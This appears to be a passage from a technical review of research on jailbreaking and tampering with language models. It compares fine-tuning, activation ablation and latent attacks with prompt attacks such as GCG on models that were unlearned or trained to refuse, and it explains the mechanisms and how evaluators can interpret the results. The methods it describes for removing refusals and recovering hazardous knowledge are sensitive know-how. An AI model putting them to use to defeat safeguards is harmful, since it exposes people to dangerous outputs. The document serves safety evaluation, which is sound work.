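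| Tampering attack | Correlation with the best prompt attack | How often it was stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.58 | Beat 54% of prompt attacks |
| Latent | 0.66 | Beat 72% of prompt attacks |
| Pruning | 0.87 | Beat 20% of prompt attacks |
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | 0.84 | Beat 51% of prompt attacks |
| Better of the two adversarial fine-tunings | −0.16 | Matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 models |

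The last row uses a much stricter comparison than the others. The latent attack's 72% counts comparisons with every individual prompt attack, not just with the best one on each model. If the latent attack had beaten four of the five prompt attacks on every model but lost to the best, its share would still be 80%. So with a share of 72%, it could have beaten the best prompt attack on anywhere from none of the models to 72% of them. For the embedding attack, the range is from none to 54%.

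An internal attack's strength is also separate from how well its results correlate with those of prompt attacks. Suppose the best prompt attack raises the accuracy of three models by 2, 5 and 10 points. An internal attack that raises it by 0.4, 1 and 2 points ranks the models perfectly but badly underestimates the risk. Pruning behaves roughly like this. An internal attack that adds 40 points to all three gives a conservative estimate of the risk but doesn't show which model is more vulnerable. Adversarial fine-tuning is closer to that.

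Casper (2025), in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk by one of the paper's co-authors, recommends fine-tuning attacks to evaluators who want a conservative estimate, even for closed models. The 64 out of 65 supports this, but the estimate can be very loose:

| Unlearning method | Accuracy before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
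|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The original Llama 3 8B scored 70%, and guessing would score about 25%. Tampering recovered most of the lost accuracy in both the rerouted model and the ELM model, but the best prompt attack gained only 2 points on the rerouted model and 14 on the ELM model. The two models look about equally exposed if judged by the last column alone.

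Fine-tuning must have recovered some of the answers these models gave, because teaching them new answers can't fully explain the gains. Some runs used papers on hazardous biology, which could have taught the answers, but one run took a single training step on 64 examples of non-hazardous biology and still raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

For activation attacks, this leaves only a moderate correlation. The conservative estimates came from changing the weights by training, and the results don't show that an embedding or latent attack gives an upper bound. Both of these attacks used a single perturbation of limited size, applied to the words that introduce the test, and these restrictions break the upper-bound argument. None of the six tampering attacks was directional ablation, so the experiment doesn't test ORTHO.

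Even the moderate correlation is less secure than 65 data points would suggest, because eight checkpoints from one training run are closely related. Che and colleagues warn against treating their p-values as a formal test. They also tried a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team couldn't see, which is closer to the case evaluators care about. Correlations with it were weaker, and the paper reports clear ones only for pruning and harmless fine-tuning. Adversarial fine-tuning was still at least as strong as the private attack on 60 of the 65 models.

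Prompt attacks predicted one another well, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, so an evaluator who wants to predict the success of a typical prompt attack should probably run other prompt attacks. Tampering attacks helped predict the worst case. When Che and colleagues predicted the success of the strongest prompt attack on models from a held-out unlearning method, adding tampering attacks to a set of four predictors raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. They think this understates the benefit, because the two strongest prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, are unusually alike, and a new attack might not resemble them.

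### Models trained to refuse

Stopping a refusal differs from recovering unlearned knowledge, so Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine versions of Llama 3 8B and scored the answers with StrongREJECT. The nine included the original model, versions hardened with circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and TAR, and one version trained to comply with everything.

The better of the two adversarial fine-tunings beat the best prompt attack on eight of the nine models. The exception was the model trained to comply, which had little refusal to remove. With so few models, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and prompt attacks. The correlations of 0.58 and 0.66 therefore apply to unlearning, and there's no comparable evidence that a latent attack's success predicts which refusal-trained models are vulnerable to prompt attacks.

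The conservative estimate also failed for a stronger attack, Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs. Across the nine models, the tampering attacks' success correlated with Cascade's but didn't generally exceed it. Fine-tuning succeeded more than five single-turn prompt attacks, but its success evidently isn't an upper bound for all prompt attacks.

### What a suffix does to the refusal direction

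Results from internal attacks would be a better guide to prompt attacks if both kinds of attack worked through the same mechanism. Arditi and colleagues looked for a shared mechanism in Qwen 1.8B. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each in three forms: alone, with a suffix that worked as a jailbreak, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last token and the refusal direction.

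The similarity was high for the plain requests and stayed high with a random suffix. With the jailbreak suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless requests. So adding the suffix to the prompt had something like the effect of ablation on the model's activations.

They then looked for the parts of the model responsible. Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, the amount of refusal direction in the stream is a sum of separate contributions:

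$$\hat{r}^{\top}x = \sum_k \hat{r}^{\top}o_k,$$

where $o_k$ is the output of component $k$ and the sum includes the initial embedding. With $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, an attention head that outputs $(2, 1, 5)$ contributes 2. They picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests. These heads normally attend to the request, but with the jailbreak suffix they attended mostly to the suffix instead and wrote much less of the refusal direction.

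This result comes from one suffix on one small model, and the measurements don't prove that losing the direction caused the compliance. A direct test would restore the direction while keeping the suffix, and check whether the model refuses again. Arditi and colleagues also mention an earlier paper in which suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings could be right if a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, as Zhang and Sun argue, and the suffix affects only refusal.

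Other suffixes shift attention too. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, ran GCG on 100 AdvBench requests to each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For every attention head, they added up the attention on the words of the harmful request and divided it by the attention those words got when the request was sent alone. If the request gets 40% of a head's attention when sent alone and 12% during the attack, the ratio is 0.3. On Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio was about 0.8 when the search started and 0.3 when it finished. Any added text takes some attention from the request, but the suffix stayed the same length throughout the search, so the further drop must come from the choice of tokens.

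They found the same pattern for AutoDAN and for many-shot jailbreaking, which puts a long series of compliant example exchanges before the request. For these attacks, they started with finished attacks and replaced some of the attack text with the letter "x". As they replaced less of it, attention to the request fell and the success rate rose. This is weaker evidence than the GCG result, because readable text might draw more attention than a row of x's whether or not it is a jailbreak. Harmless text of the same length would be a better control.

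If this account is right, a GCG suffix and ORTHO interrupt the same process at different points. The suffix keeps certain heads from attending to the harmful request, while ORTHO leaves that attention intact but prevents the heads from writing the result. A defence that restores attention to the request might therefore stop GCG but have no effect on ORTHO.

### Searching for a suffix that removes the direction

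Searching for text that suppresses the refusal direction connects the two kinds of attack more directly. Cakar and colleagues did this in July 2026 with activation-guided GCG, which keeps GCG's token swaps but drops the target opening. It scores each suffix by how much of the refusal direction remains in the hidden states. Like SM, it is an internally guided prompt attack.

They compared several versions of the loss. One looks only at the layer $\ell^*$ and token position $p^*$ where the direction was found, and another averages over all $L$ layers and all positions in the set $\mathcal{P}$:

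$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}} = \big(\hat{r}^{\top}h_{p^*}^{(\ell^*)}\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{L\,|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{p}\big(\hat{r}^{\top}h_{p}^{(\ell)}\big)^2.$$

Suppose four sites have components of 4, 1, 1 and 2, and the first is the chosen site. The single-site loss is 16 and the average over all four sites is 5.5. A suffix that changes the components to 0, 3, 3 and 4 reduces the single-site loss to 0 but raises the average to 8.5.

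Cakar and colleagues found that suppressing the direction everywhere worked better than suppressing it at one site. The earlier student version of the project, by Kehe and colleagues, found the opposite. Both versions used Llama 2 7B, 200 search steps and one shared suffix per method.

| Method | 2026: keywords | 2026: HarmBench judge | 2025: keywords | 2025: HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
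| No attack | 39% | 0% | 39% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% | 76% | 1% |
| Single site | 84% | 4% | 82% | 6% |
| Single site, pushed below zero | 81% | 3% | 82% | 1% |
| One layer, all positions | 81% | 1% | 71% | 0% |
| One position, all layers | 76% | 0% | 74% | 1% |
| All layers and positions | 91% | 1% | 75% | 0% |
| Directional ablation | 98% | 62% | 98% | 56% |

The case for suppressing the direction everywhere rests on the 91% in the keyword column. But the keyword rule already gives the unattacked model 39%, and by HarmBench's judge the single site did slightly better in both years. The all-sites figure also changed by 16 points between versions, more than twice its 7-point lead over the single site. The versions trained on different prompts, which may explain some of that change. I'm inclined not to draw any conclusion from these numbers about where refusal is located, and Cakar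 and colleagues acknowledge that the broader loss may simply give the search a better signal.

In both versions, removing the direction from the activations produced harmful answers to more than half of the requests, while searching for text that would remove it produced almost none. The success rates don't show whether the suffixes failed to suppress the direction or suppressed it without getting useful answers. Fu and colleagues kept GCG's target opening in SM's loss because of the second problem.

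Kehe and colleagues also measured how far the activations under each suffix were from those under ablation. The distance was about 360 with no suffix and between 380 and 430 with a suffix, so every suffix left the model further from the ablated state than using none. This suggests that a suffix is a much larger and messier change than ablation. The suffixes may still have altered the refusal direction, since the many other changes they make could account for the extra distance. The measurements need some caution because several of the cosine similarities reported beside them are slightly above 1, which is impossible except through rounding.

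### Evidence that jailbreaks work in different ways

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether successful jailbreaks share an internal signature. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts covering 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests, and ran them on five models. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the hidden state at the prompt's last token whether an attack would succeed.

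On attack types seen in training, the best probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two. The researchers then took the ten most successful attacks and left each one out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted attack was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing, though those for Ministral 8B did consistently better. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

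That reading is reasonable, because if every jailbreak worked only by suppressing one direction, even a linear probe should have found that direction and carried over to new attacks. But the probe could also have failed because it had learned to tell attack methods apart. Some methods succeed far more often than others (on Ministral, the median method worked 26% of the time and the best more than 90%), so a probe could score well just by recognising the method. It would then fail on an unfamiliar attack even if all the attacks disabled refusal in the same way. Balancing successes and failures within each attack method would help to rule this out.

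How a study labels success also matters. Kirch and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if HarmBench's judge accepted the answer, so an attack that garbles the spelling of a request might suppress refusal completely and still count as a failure because the model misreads the question.

They also used the probes to choose changes to the activations. On 100 plain harmful requests, the most effective change nearly doubled the success rate, and non-linear probes gave larger and more reliable effects than linear ones. So something the probes detected influences compliance, though this doesn't show that the original jailbreaks worked by changing it.

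The results on shared and distinct mechanisms are compatible. Prompts may suppress refusal in different ways, such as drawing attention away from the request or making it look like fiction, and still reduce the same direction later in the model's computation. This may not explain every jailbreak, since some GCG prompts still work on a model that ReFAT has trained to refuse without that direction. An internal attack on one direction can therefore miss weaknesses that a prompt exploits.

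### Reading the two results together

An evaluator who runs both kinds of attack on a model will see one of four combinations of results. The examples come from comparisons discussed earlier and use HarmBench's judge.

| Internal attack | Prompt attack | Example | What the evaluator may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Qwen 7B, ORTHO and GCG | The unmodified model can be jailbroken by text, and the edited one also complies |
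| High | Low | Llama 2 7B, ablation and 200-step suffixes | The model can produce the answers, and these prompts didn't get them |
| Low | High | Llama 2 70B with its system prompt, ORTHO and prompt-specific GCG | The internal attack missed something that text can exploit |
| Low | Low | Llama 2 70B with its system prompt, ORTHO and universal GCG | These two attacks failed under these conditions |

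When prompt attacks and internal attacks both have high success rates, the prompt result is enough to show that the model is vulnerable when deployed behind an interface. The internal result also shows that someone with the weights doesn't need to search for prompts. It doesn't show that the two attacks exploit the same weakness, so a defence against one still has to be tested against the other.

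Evaluators need to be most careful when interpreting results where internal attacks succeed often but prompt attacks rarely do. If the weights are public, the internal result alone shows that the safeguard can be removed. For a closed model, it is a warning, and evaluators should run longer searches and try other kinds of prompt attack, including multi-turn ones. If those also fail, the gap between internal and prompt success may be real. In Che and colleagues' experiment, tampering gained 40 points against the rerouted model, while the best prompt attack gained only 2.

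If the internal attack does worse than the prompt attack, the evaluator should suspect a flaw in the internal attack. The model produced the answers under the prompt attack, so it is capable of producing them. The edit may have missed some matrices, used a poor direction or been calibrated under the wrong system prompt. Reporting such a model as resistant to tampering would be a mistake.

Low success with both attacks is the least informative result, because the model may be robust, it may lack the relevant knowledge, or both attacks may be weak. This result can be misleading. On Llama 2 70B, for example, ORTHO succeeded on most requests once the system prompt was removed. Before calling a model robust, an evaluator should at least try fine-tuning, which was the most damaging attack across the 21 models in *TamperBench*. If fine-tuning on harmless text brings out harmful answers, the model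 already had the knowledge.
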